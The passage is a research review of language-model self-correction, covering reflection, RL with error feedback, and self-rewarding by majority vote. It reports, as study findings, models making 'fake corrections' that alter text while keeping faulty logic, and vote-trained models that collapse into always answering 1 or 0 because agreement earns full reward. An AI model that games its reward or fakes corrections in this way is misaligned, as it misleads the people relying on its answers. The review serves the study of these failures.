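RL also improved first answers much more than it improved reflection. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after RL. In the 7-billion-parameter model, first answers improved by 7.7 points, while the gain from reflection grew by only 0.1. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. This agrees with the result for single-attempt RL in the SCoRe experiments.

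### Corrections on the way to an answer

The "first try" in this study can be very long. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote about 9,200 tokens on average before it first stated an answer. If it made an arithmetic slip after 2,000 tokens and fixed it a few lines later, both the slip and the repair counted as part of the first try. Some of the improvement in first answers after RL could therefore come from catching more errors along the way, but the study's method can't show whether it does.

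Kou and colleagues found some evidence that reasoning models catch their mistakes as they think. They took partly finished, correct solutions, made copies with one arithmetic error, and had OLMo-3 continue both versions. After RL, the model wrote "wait" within two sentences of an error 73.7% of the time, up from 47.1%. It also wrote "wait" more often when there was no error, 25.4% of the time, up from 19.9%.

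A standard measure of how well a signal separates two cases is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A signal that appears equally often with and without an error has a d′ of zero. For "wait", d′ rose from 0.77 to 1.29, so the word became a better sign of an error as well as a more frequent one. This was a single training run on a 7-billion-weight model. When RL followed SFT instead, a version of the measure that counted all such phrases changed much less, from 0.82 to 1.02.

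Models catch planted errors more easily than their own, as Wu and colleagues found with multiplication and Sudoku. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, saw a similar contrast in reasoning models. They inserted errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the traces of four small open models. Qwen3-4B openly recovered from the error in 42.7% of school mathematics problems and 81.9% of competition problems. On the school problems, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rarely corrected the error in the trace, but in 55% to 78% of cases they still gave the right final answer after a trace that had reached a wrong one.

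The models might have made these silent corrections by solving the problem again when writing the final answer. To test this, Phan and colleagues hid the question at that stage or made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". Some silent corrections still occurred, and counting words like "wait" would miss them. But on unaltered problems, where any errors were the models' own, at most about 11% of the traces that reached a wrong conclusion led to a right final answer.

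### Errors that models can fix but don't

Models can often correct a mistake once something points it out. *FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), short for "forest of errors", studied how errors in a trace lead to further errors. A root mistake and the several others it produces form a tree, and a trace can contain many such trees. Correcting a root mistake slowed the growth of new errors, but correcting only its consequences did not.

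The researchers then inserted prompts into Qwen3-8B's traces telling it that there was an error. During its first complete solution, the model truly corrected the error in 67.1% of cases and made a "fake correction" in another 32.4%, changing the text but continuing with the same faulty logic. During later solutions to the same problem, fake corrections rose to 64.2% and refusals to 31.1%, leaving true corrections in about 5% of cases. Because the prompt told the model that there was an error, the 67.1% doesn't measure how often it catches mistakes on its own. The errors came from early in the trace, so the model had built more work on them by the later solutions, which may partly explain why it corrected fewer of them.

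Without such prompts, later solutions seldom helped. Figures in *FoE* imply that five models recovered from only 5% to 8% of wrong first solutions on AIME 2025. They also lost right answers two to four times as often as they recovered from wrong ones. Kang and colleagues also found that later work rarely rescues a wrong start, but they found a small net gain for every model they tested. Different definitions may explain some of the disagreement. Kang and colleagues started from the first line that stated an answer, however tentatively, while *FoE* starts from a complete first solution.

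Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, found that the checks models made after an answer were mostly shallow. The models reviewed their steps without working out why an error might have occurred or changing their approach. When the researchers prompted them to do both, the models fixed 43 of 62 cases in which self-correction had previously failed. Because the test included only failures, it doesn't show how many right answers the same prompt would change to wrong ones.

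Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave the gap between ability and behaviour a name, the self-correction blind spot. Suppose the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the answer "3" appears in the user's message. The model points out the error and gives the right answer. If the same "3" is already in the model's own reply, the model may simply stop there. Tsui measured the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

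A model that corrects 80% of errors in the user's message but only 20% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. Across 14 open non-reasoning models, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% without any training. The models evidently could fix many of these errors but rarely did so in their own text.

Tsui attributes this to the training data. The typical example contains no correction words in ordinary SFT data sets, but 30 to 170 in two large sets of reasoning traces. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 such traces reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or even a negative one, meaning they did slightly better with errors in their own replies.

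Kang and colleagues found that corrective examples did not improve repair, which seems to contradict this. But their training sets all contained a lot of reflection and differed only in its outcome, whereas Tsui's model had seen very little reflection before fine-tuning. Tsui also used planted errors. When he took errors that models had actually made and missed, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. It is unclear whether they missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge or because they still failed to apply it.

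*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested four small open models and suggests that they have trouble both noticing their errors and correcting them. The models mainly failed to notice errors as they reasoned, and inserting expressions of low confidence steered them away from wrong lines of reasoning. But even when the researchers showed them where the error was, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

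### When a format repair looks like a correction

Automatic scoring can also make a model appear to correct itself when it hasn't. If a scoring program can't find an answer in the model's text, it marks the problem wrong. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 problems correctly and 20 incorrectly, and runs out of tokens before stating an answer to the other 10. It scores 70%. When asked to review its work, it states correct answers to 8 of those 10, and its score rises to 78%. The model may have already worked out those eight answers in its first attempt, but the scores make them look like corrected mistakes.

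Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, split the change in accuracy after revision into three parts:

total change = content change + format gains − format losses

Content change covers only the cases where the program could read both answers. Format gains are right answers that became readable after revision, and format losses are right answers that became unreadable. Format losses can therefore make revision look harmful. Revision appeared to lower accuracy when the researchers used prompts that often cut off the revised answer, and to raise it when they fixed those prompts, but the content change was small both times.

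The researchers tested five small open models, with 0.8 to 12 billion weights, on several tasks. In the 12 combinations of model and task where unreadable answers were common enough to matter, format effects were larger than content effects. They then forced the models to state a readable answer from the reasoning already written. This removed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the content change. Some of the remaining gap may be real correction, since text that becomes readable can also contain a new answer.

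Tables that sort answers only into right and wrong, such as SCoRe's, can't separate the two effects. The problem is smaller in *First Try Matters*, which used a language model to look for answers anywhere in the trace without requiring a fixed format.

### Tests on larger and newer models

Most of this evidence comes from open models, many of them small, partly because Tsui's test requires inserting text into a model's reply, which most closed models don't allow. It doesn't establish the limits of the strongest systems of late 2026. Tsui was able to test two Anthropic models, and measured blind spots of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model.

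Chen, Qu and Wang also tested two much larger models from 2026, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. The content change was exactly zero in all five combinations of model and task, even though total accuracy rose by as much as 27.5 points. This part of the study was small, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested a separate review after the answer, not checks within a reasoning trace.

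Tasks without an answer key may be harder to self-correct. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight leading models of 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write original trick questions. Each needed an obvious but wrong answer and one right answer. When a question failed, the model had to explain why and try again. The average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%, but only failed questions were retried, so it couldn't have fallen. Of the 567 retries that failed, 85% failed for the same kind of reason as before, such as copying a known question. Models sold for their reasoning gained no more than the others. (Language models did the grading, and agreed only moderately with human graders.)

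Strong models can do much better with a reliable outside check. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), models used a tool to test the web links in their citations and replace those that failed. With GPT-5.1, only 0.6% of the links in the final answers were dead. The smaller GPT-5-nano used the same tool but left 7.5% of its links dead, because it kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, for up to 14 rounds.

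## How can training turn a failure into a lasting change?

RL can make an improvement permanent, unlike a correction within a conversation. However, a pass/fail score discards most of the information in a failure. When the averaging program crashes on an empty list, the error message gives the cause, division by zero, and the line where it happened. RLVR replaces that message with a score of 0, and GRPO penalises every token in the program equally.

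Researchers have tried to use more of that information by rewarding models for useful explanations of their failures, training them on the corrected answers, and using error messages to score attempts token by token. The experiments below trained only small open models, with at most 14 billion weights.

### Rewarding the explanation

*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil et al., 2025) trained models to write better reflections. The model attempts a task, and a checker marks the attempt right or wrong. After a wrong attempt, the model writes a short explanation of what went wrong and tries again with the explanation in view. If the second attempt succeeds, GRPO rewards only the tokens of the reflection, not those of either answer, because the aim is to teach the model to reflect well in general rather than to answer one kind of question. The checker gives only a pass or a fail, so the model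 has to work out the cause of the failure itself.

One task was function calling, in which the model chooses a software tool and fills in its settings, and the result has to match the answer key exactly. The other was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 76 from 4, 73, 4 and 23 with (4 × 23 − 73) × 4. The table shows accuracy in per cent for five of the ten combinations of model and task.

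| Small open model (task) | Untrained, first try | Untrained, after retry | Trained, first try | Trained, after retry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-1.5B (function calling) | 32.6 | 34.8 | 48.6 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2-7B (function calling) | 66.4 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (function calling) | 64.9 | 70.9 | 68.7 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (Countdown) | 6.0 | 10.2 | 34.9 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Countdown) | 31.7 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 50.3 |

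With a retry, the trained Qwen2-7B slightly outperformed an untrained model ten times its size, Qwen2-72B, which scored 76.6%. The checker helps raise the retry scores by letting the model change only wrong answers, as in the earlier experiments that Huang and colleagues criticised.

Most of the improvement came on first tries, which the models made without a reflection to help them. On function calling, accuracy after a retry rose by an average of 9.0 points, of which 7.8 came from better first tries. On Countdown, first tries accounted for 12.3 of 16.0 points. This is surprising, since the training never rewarded an answer. Bensal and colleagues suggest that learning to reflect improved the models' reasoning in general. At least for Countdown, the explanation may be simpler. A reflection that leads to success may contain the right equation or a good method for finding it, so rewarding the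 reflection would also train the model on the task.

The experiments don't settle this, because they never took a model trained to reflect on one task and tested it on the other. They also compare the trained models only with untrained ones, so ordinary GRPO on the same problems might have done as well or better. The training did little harm to the models' other abilities. Most scores on four general benchmarks changed by less than a point, and the largest drop was 2.1 points, for Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics. The training sometimes failed, as with Llama-3.2-3B, which could not learn to correct itself on function calling.

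### Training on the corrected answer

A model trained this way still has to reflect and try again to get the full benefit. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, added a step that trains the model to give the corrected answer straight away. Their method, ERL, works as follows:

1. The model attempts a task and receives a reward and a written description of the result.
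2. If the attempt fell short, the model writes a reflection, drawing on a stored reflection that helped before.
3. The model makes a second attempt with the new reflection in view.
4. RL updates the weights using both attempts and the reflection, which gets the second attempt's reward.
5. If the second attempt earned a reward, the model trains to produce it from the task alone, without the reflection.

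Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model produces the text y after reading x. The last step minimises

−log π(second attempt | task)

averaged over the successful second attempts. It is a form of self-distillation, since the model learns to do without the extra information what it has already done with it.

At first, the researchers had the model reflect on successful attempts too. It sometimes wrote shortcuts that applied only to the current puzzle, so they limited reflection to failed attempts.

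The tests of ERL used two grid games and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require searching Wikipedia. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target, and in Frozen Lake, the player has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The games were simple, and the Sokoban puzzles had one box and could be solved in eight moves or fewer. But the model saw the grid as letters and wasn't told the rules, so it had to learn from experience which letter was the box and what each move did. The scores below are average rewards, which for the two games equal the share of puzzles solved.

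| Small open model | Task | RLVR | ERL | ERL without reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | Frozen Lake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Frozen Lake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Olmo-3-7B | HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The big gain on Sokoban probably came in large part from learning rules the model hadn't been given. When it reflects on the games, the model is prompted to write a rulebook covering what the symbols mean, what each move does and which strategies work. Every puzzle has the same rules, so one good rulebook helps with all of them. The model has less to discover in HotpotQA, and the gains there were smaller.

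Olmo-3-7B gained much less on Sokoban than Qwen3-4B. It did slightly better, at 0.24, when Shi and colleagues switched off the stored reflections. They suggest that a model that reflects poorly may store an early mistake and keep building on it.

The last column shows a version that retried with its first attempt in view but wrote no reflection. With Qwen3-4B, it still solved 59% of the Sokoban puzzles, so reflection explains only part of the gain over RLVR. No published comparison leaves out the final training step, so that step's own contribution to the lasting improvement is unknown.

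### Scoring each token with the error message in view

ERL trains the model on complete second attempts. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, instead use the feedback to find the faulty part of the first attempt. After a failure, their method, SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), adds the feedback to the model's prompt without generating a new attempt. It then computes how probable each token of the first attempt, and each alternative to that token, would have been with the feedback in the prompt.

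The model without the feedback is called the student, and the same model with the feedback is the teacher. SDPO minimises the distance between their predictions at every position in the attempt:

loss = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) )

x is the task, f is the feedback, and y₍<t₎ is the attempt up to position t. The dot stands for all possible next tokens. The algorithm holds the teacher's probabilities fixed during each update, so the student moves towards the teacher and not the other way round.

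In an example from the paper, Qwen3-8B had to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It correctly wrote `list(range(1, n + 1))`. The user then replied, "Don't include n." Given this feedback, the model assigned most tokens in the function about the same probability as before. The probabilities changed mainly in the range, where `n + 1` now had to become `n`.

The training signal for a token is the logarithm of a ratio, the teacher's probability for it (with the feedback) divided by the student's (without it). Suppose that, after `n`, the student gives `+ 1` a probability of 90% and a closing bracket 5%, while the teacher gives them 10% and 85%. The signal is then log(0.10 / 0.90), or about −2.2, for `+ 1` and log(0.85 / 0.05), or about +2.8, for the bracket. The bracket gets a positive signal even though the model never wrote it at that point. SDPO can therefore learn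 from a group of attempts that all failed, which plain GRPO cannot.

Besides error messages, SDPO shows the teacher a successful attempt at the same problem, if there is one, as a sample solution. On programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 39.9% when trained with error messages alone, 42.6% with successful attempts alone, and 48.3% with both. Adding the failed attempt to the teacher's prompt lowered the result to 44.5%, because it made the teacher more likely to stick to the same approach.

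### Did SDPO learn a skill or a set of problems?

The best-known result for SDPO comes from LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 competition programming problems. Qwen3-8B scored 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. But the model was tested on the same 131 problems it trained on. Training used half of each problem's test cases, and the final evaluation used all of them.

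In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the problems into two halves, trained on one and tested on the other. The table shows the change in points on the test half.

| Small open model | GRPO | SDPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +2.6 | −9.9 |

SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score on its training problems by 18.4 points, even when the researchers scored it only on test cases it had not seen in training. The change was therefore lasting, but tied to particular problems. On the Qwen models, SDPO led GRPO on those problems early in training, but GRPO overtook it after about 160 updates.

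In science, Hübotter and colleagues did test on new questions, though from the same subjects as the training. SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6% across four sciences, a tool-use task and two models. In their own runs, Adhinarta and colleagues also found that SDPO could match or beat GRPO in the subject it trained on, but that it lowered accuracy in other areas. Training Qwen3-8B on chemistry with SDPO reduced accuracy in those areas by an average of 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by 1.6.

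### Learning while solving a single problem

Hübotter and colleagues also used SDPO on one hard programming question at a time, where memorising the problem does no harm because it is the only one that matters. The model makes 16 attempts, the algorithm updates the weights using the error messages, and the updated model tries again.

They tested this on nine questions where Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of finding a solution in 64 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of cases. Sampling repeatedly from the unchanged model succeeded in 41.5%, and a long conversation that kept earlier error messages in the prompt succeeded in 35.6%. SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as either to reach a 22% chance of success. (These rates leave out questions that none of the three methods ever solved.)

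After 321 attempts, SDPO solved one question that neither of the other methods did. At the start, the model could not solve most of the hard questions even occasionally after seeing feedback from one attempt, so the solution must have come from small corrections that built up over many updates rather than from a single hint. Storing these corrections in the weights also avoids a limit on long conversations, where old error messages must eventually be dropped to fit new ones. But the experiment measured only whether the model solved the question it was working on, not whether the updates helped with others.

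### What the teacher sees and the student doesn't

One explanation for SDPO's poor results on new problems is that the teacher has information the student will never have. *DemoPSD* (2026) cites a proof that the student cannot fully match such a teacher, however large the model is. According to the paper, when training continues anyway, the student starts to associate particular problems with their answers, and its performance peaks early and then declines.

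The teacher may also discourage self-correction. A model that has seen a correct solution is less likely to write "wait" or consider an alternative, so a student trained to imitate it does both less often. Hübotter and colleagues saw this as an advantage. SDPO's answers were more accurate than GRPO's and, on average, less than a third as long. On one chemistry question, the GRPO model wrote "Wait" 25 times and got the answer wrong after 5,549 tokens, while the SDPO model answered correctly in 764 tokens.

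In mathematics, however, the same tendency can be harmful. In *Rebellious Student* (2026), Qwen3-8B-Base's score fell to zero within 20 updates of SDPO training. The paper attributes this collapse to the suppression of words such as "wait" and "hmm". This fits the evidence that such words can signal that a model has found a mistake, but the answers also became much longer, so the collapse alone doesn't prove the cause.

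A possible compromise is to use the teacher only when ordinary rewards provide no learning signal. *I-SDPO* (2026) describes a method that uses self-distillation while all attempts at a problem fail, and rewards once some succeed. On four science subjects, Qwen3-8B averaged 70.3% with this method, compared with 65.7% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO. The study tested only one model on one benchmark.

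### How a better teacher can make the student worse

In *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) proved that SDPO can make a student worse by moving it towards a teacher that is better on average. Their example has three possible answers. The last two columns show the direction and relative size of the change after a very small training step, first with SDPO's loss and then with the loss of DistIL, the alternative they propose.

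| Answer | Reward | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Change with SDPO | Change with DistIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | +0.13 | +0.25 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.64 | −0.40 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | +0.52 | +0.15 |
| Average reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | −0.19 | +0.05 |

SDPO's loss depends on the ratio between the student's and teacher's probabilities for each answer. The student gives the mediocre answer nine times the teacher's probability, so the update reduces that answer's probability sharply. The other answers gain what it loses, but each answer's change is also proportional to its current probability. The bad answer starts at 0.50 and the excellent one at only 0.05, so the bad answer gains about four times as much. The student's average reward falls, even though the teacher's is higher.

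DistIL uses cross-entropy, which weights each answer by the teacher's probability:

loss = −Σ π(answer | task, feedback) × log π(answer | task)

With this loss, a small step moves the student straight towards the teacher, so the average reward rises in proportion to the teacher's advantage. In the example, that advantage is 0.325 − 0.275 = 0.05.

A second proof concerns choices with later consequences. SDPO corrects each token separately, without accounting for how it affects later tokens. Suppose a task has two steps, and the first offers options a, b and c. The student and teacher both give each option a probability of 1/3, but their probabilities differ for the step after a. SDPO corrects only the second step. An update that accounts for this later difference also lowers the student's probability of choosing a to 1/5 and raises those of b and c to 2/5 each. If only b earns a reward, SDPO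 converges to an average reward of 1/3 and the fuller update to 2/5.

This proves that SDPO can settle on a worse policy (the model's way of choosing outputs), but not that it usually does. The example also depends on where the reward is. If a were rewarded instead, the fuller update would lower the average from 1/3 to 1/5. Steering away from later disagreement helps only when that disagreement signals a problem.

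DistIL includes both the new loss and the credit for later consequences. Its guarantee of improvement covers only very small steps and assumes that the feedback makes the model better on average. That assumption may not hold if an error message is misleading or the model is too weak to understand it. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion weights, and they think such training works only if the model is good at using information in its prompt.

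Agrawal and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on science questions, where it averaged 76.1% after training with DistIL, 73.0% with SDPO and 71.1% with GRPO. On LiveCodeBench v6, it scored 48.2%, 46.7% and 40.5% respectively, but it was again tested on the problems used in training.

The mathematics results are better evidence because the test problems were separate from the training set. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 738 very hard problems, with full solutions as feedback. GRPO left the model unchanged because it had no successful attempts to learn from. On AIME 2025, the model scored 50.3% before training, 43.1% after SFT on the solutions, 49.6% after SDPO and 55.3% after DistIL. On four other mathematics tests, DistIL added 1.0 to 3.9 points. A model can evidently learn something general from problems it cannot yet solve, although here it learned from full solutions, not just reports of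 its errors.

### Writing lessons for later tasks

In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) trained a model to draw lessons from one task that will help with the next, such as "every division needs a check", and to write them down. None of the methods above explicitly trains a model to do this.

The setup uses two copies of Qwen2.5-7B. One copy, the actor, attempts a batch of three or five tasks. The other, the reflector, reads what happened and writes new general instructions for the actor, which then attempts a different batch. The actor's weights never change, so anything it learns from one batch to the next must be in the instructions. RL trains only the reflector. In training, the reflector's reward is the actor's success when the actor repeats the same batch with the new instructions, although the prompt tells the reflector to write for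 future tasks.

A reflector could succeed by memorising good instructions for the tasks it trained on. To rule this out, the researchers tested it on types of task that were not in its training. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of a house, it trained on tasks such as heating or cleaning an object and putting it somewhere. The test included cooling an object, and the reflector wrote new instructions for the actor to look for the fridge. The researchers also used MiniHack, a set of small grid-based games. The table gives success rates in per cent with batches of three.

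| New type of task | Original instructions | Untrained reflector | Trained reflector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld: cool and place | 13.3 | 42.4 | 49.2 |
| ALFWorld: place two objects | 27.7 | 34.6 | 42.5 |
| MiniHack: dark room | 35.0 | 48.4 | 51.9 |
| MiniHack: read | 29.1 | 34.7 | 38.4 |
| MiniHack: put on | 24.8 | 26.6 | 30.0 |
| MiniHack: zap | 10.4 | 18.8 | 14.1 |

With batches of five, the trained reflector beat the untrained one on all six types, but many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The untrained model could already write useful instructions, so training mostly strengthened an existing ability.

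The scores probably overstate what the method would achieve in use. Each run produced ten sets of instructions, and the researchers reported the one that did best on a fixed set of test tasks. This favours both reflectors over the original instructions, which were not selected this way, though the comparison between the two reflectors is fairer. A deployed system might have no fixed set of tasks for choosing the best instructions.

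Transfer to a different environment was mixed. Shalev and colleagues tested the MiniHack-trained reflectors on all six types of household task in ALFWorld. The reflector trained with batches of five beat the untrained model on four types, and raised success on heating tasks from 21.9% to 40.6%. The one trained with batches of three did worse than the untrained model on all six.

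## What if nothing outside the model says that it failed?

The reflector in the last experiment learned from whether the actor succeeded, as determined by a simulated house or game. Such training relies on an answer key, a test suite or a simulator to determine which attempts succeed, though papers often call it self-improvement because no person writes the corrections. Even STaR, the "Self-Taught Reasoner", needs an answer key. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that when the model can't solve a problem, it is given the answer and writes reasoning that leads to it.

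Many questions have no answer key, so the model has to supply its own reward. This helps only if the model can distinguish its good answers from its bad ones.

### When a model judges better than it answers

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this ability. A model writes many answers to each problem, rates each one, and keeps those it rates highly. The generation–verification gap is the accuracy gained by this selection:

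gap = accuracy of the kept answers − accuracy of all the answers

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 40 are right. If it keeps 30 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, 67% of the kept answers are right. The gap between that and the original 40% is 27 points, so training the model to imitate the kept answers should make it more accurate. If it instead keeps half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, 20 of the 50 kept answers are right, which is still 40%. The gap is then zero, and a model that imitates those answers perfectly will be right as often as before.

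Song and colleagues collected 128 answers per problem from base models released in 2023 and 2024. On factual questions, having a model select among its own answers barely changed its accuracy at any size they reported. Qwen2-72B answered 41% correctly, and selection changed that by less than 0.3 points. This makes sense, because recognising the right name or date takes much the same knowledge as recalling it.

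On 4×4 Sudoku, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, the same model solved 8.8% of puzzles and had a gap of 17 points. But the three smaller Qwen2 models had gaps of about zero, so a task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a particular model to check.

The gap also shrinks as a model trains on answers it selected itself. Song and colleagues repeated this training on school mathematics with four Qwen1.5 models, and the gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds. The rate was about the same for the 7-billion-weight model as for the 72-billion-weight one. Pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, so the models were losing some of the rarer right answers.

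### Letting the majority decide

A model can also judge its answers by how often they agree. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 64 times and treated the most common answer as correct. Attempts that gave this answer earned a reward of 1, and the others earned 0. They then trained the model with ordinary GRPO on 32 of the 64 attempts.

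Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. It trained on the test questions without their answers, but training on one benchmark also raised its scores on others. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Qwen models are known to improve under rewards unrelated to correctness, so the votes may not account for all of the gains. Llama-3.1-8B gained less on AIME, improving from 4.6% to 10.0%.

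Whether a vote helps on a problem depends on which answer is most common. Suppose the model makes ten attempts at a problem whose answer is 12. If six attempts give 12, that answer wins the vote, and GRPO assigns those six an advantage of +0.82 and the other four −1.22, the same values it would assign using an answer key.

Now suppose that only four attempts say 12, five say 15, and one says 9.

| Answer | Attempts | Advantage with an answer key | Advantage with a vote |
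| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 (right) | 4 | +1.22 | −1 |
| 15 (wrong) | 5 | −0.82 | +1 |
| 9 (wrong) | 1 | −0.82 | −1 |

The vote reinforces 15 and penalizes the right answer as much as the stray 9. If these counts reflect the model's true probabilities (40% for the right answer, 50% for 15 and 10% for 9), taking more attempts makes the right answer less likely to win. It would win a vote of ten about 30% of the time, but a vote of 64 only about 18% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates errors due to chance from errors that occur because the model's most probable answer is wrong. More attempts reduce the first kind but can't correct the second. A large majority also looks equally trustworthy whether its answer is right or wrong.

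He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, proved that if the same answer keeps winning and each update makes it more probable, the model ends up giving that answer every time.

### Why wrong votes often do little harm

The example treats one problem, but an actual update combines hundreds. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) calculated in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that a problem's own attempts account for less than 1% of how an update changes the model's output on that problem, and the other problems in the batch account for the rest. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the vote was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still made right answers more probable on 82% of those problems.

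Wrong votes cancel out if each pushes the model in a different direction. To test this, Wilson and colleagues corrupted about 20% of the rewards from an answer key in two ways and compared the resulting updates with the update from the uncorrupted rewards, using the cosine of the angle between them (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). When they corrupted rewards at random, the cosine stayed at about 1. When they always corrupted the rewards for the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones, it fell to 0.29. The error rate was the same, but the second kind of error taught the model to write less on every problem.

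An answer key still worked better over a whole training run. After 20 updates, single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with a key. The gap was larger for the majority answer over 64 attempts, whose accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with a key. Voting mostly taught the model to give its usual answer more consistently.

### Gains, then collapse

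Longer runs went much worse. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority votes, using 16 problems per update and 32 attempts at each. They trained it separately on three sets of math problems and tested it on three others. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. On two of the training sets, it roughly matched the best result of training with an answer key.

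The third set contained 17,398 harder problems, released with DAPO, the GRPO variant that discards unanimous groups. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about 75% of the accuracy that training with an answer key eventually reached, and then collapsed. By 1,200 updates, the model was writing incoherent text and answering 1 to every problem. Its reward had risen sharply because its answers all matched, which earns the highest reward that voting can give. Qwen3-14B-Base, a model twice as large, also collapsed on these problems.

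Training can go wrong while the model is still able to solve the problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) includes an example from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 updates on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the right result. All its attempts earned full reward because they agreed with each other.

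This error is shared across problems, and Wilson and colleagues found that such errors do not cancel. Their runs may have been too short to show it. They trained for 20 updates of 256 problems each, or about 5,100 problems, while the model in the 2025 study had trained on at least 6,400 when its accuracy peaked.

He and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by varying four training settings. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems with five rewards that came from the model alone, including majority votes and measures of its confidence. Training on majority votes at first matched or beat training with an answer key, but nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 updates.

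The size of the training set made more difference. Over 600 updates, the model stayed stable when it trained on 32 or 128 problems and collapsed when it trained on 512 or more. In one test, accuracy on other benchmarks improved even though the vote was wrong on almost all of 32 problems. He and colleagues suggest that a model can settle on an answer to each of a few problems without changing much else, whereas training on many problems shifts its overall behaviour. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that constantly seeing new problems pushes the model towards a shortcut that works for all of them, such as always giving the same answer. This would also explain why *TTRL* reported such large gains on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

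Several other remedies delay or prevent the collapse:

- Shafayat and colleagues could stop training near the peak by checking accuracy on 1% of the problems. This works well, but it requires answers to those problems, so it brings back a small outside check.
- They also trained on only the easiest third of the problems, and saw no collapse in three passes through them. Choosing the problems on which the model already agreed with itself most worked as well as using an answer key to choose them.
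- They kept training stable by taking all the votes from the original model, so that the model in training couldn't influence them. Accuracy was similar to that of ordinary voting before its collapse. Wilson and colleagues are less positive about this option, having found that such fixed votes deliver much less of the update that an answer key would give.
- *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a method that rewords each question and uses the votes on one version to reward answers to the other. Training stayed stable, while voting on both versions separately did not prevent the collapse.

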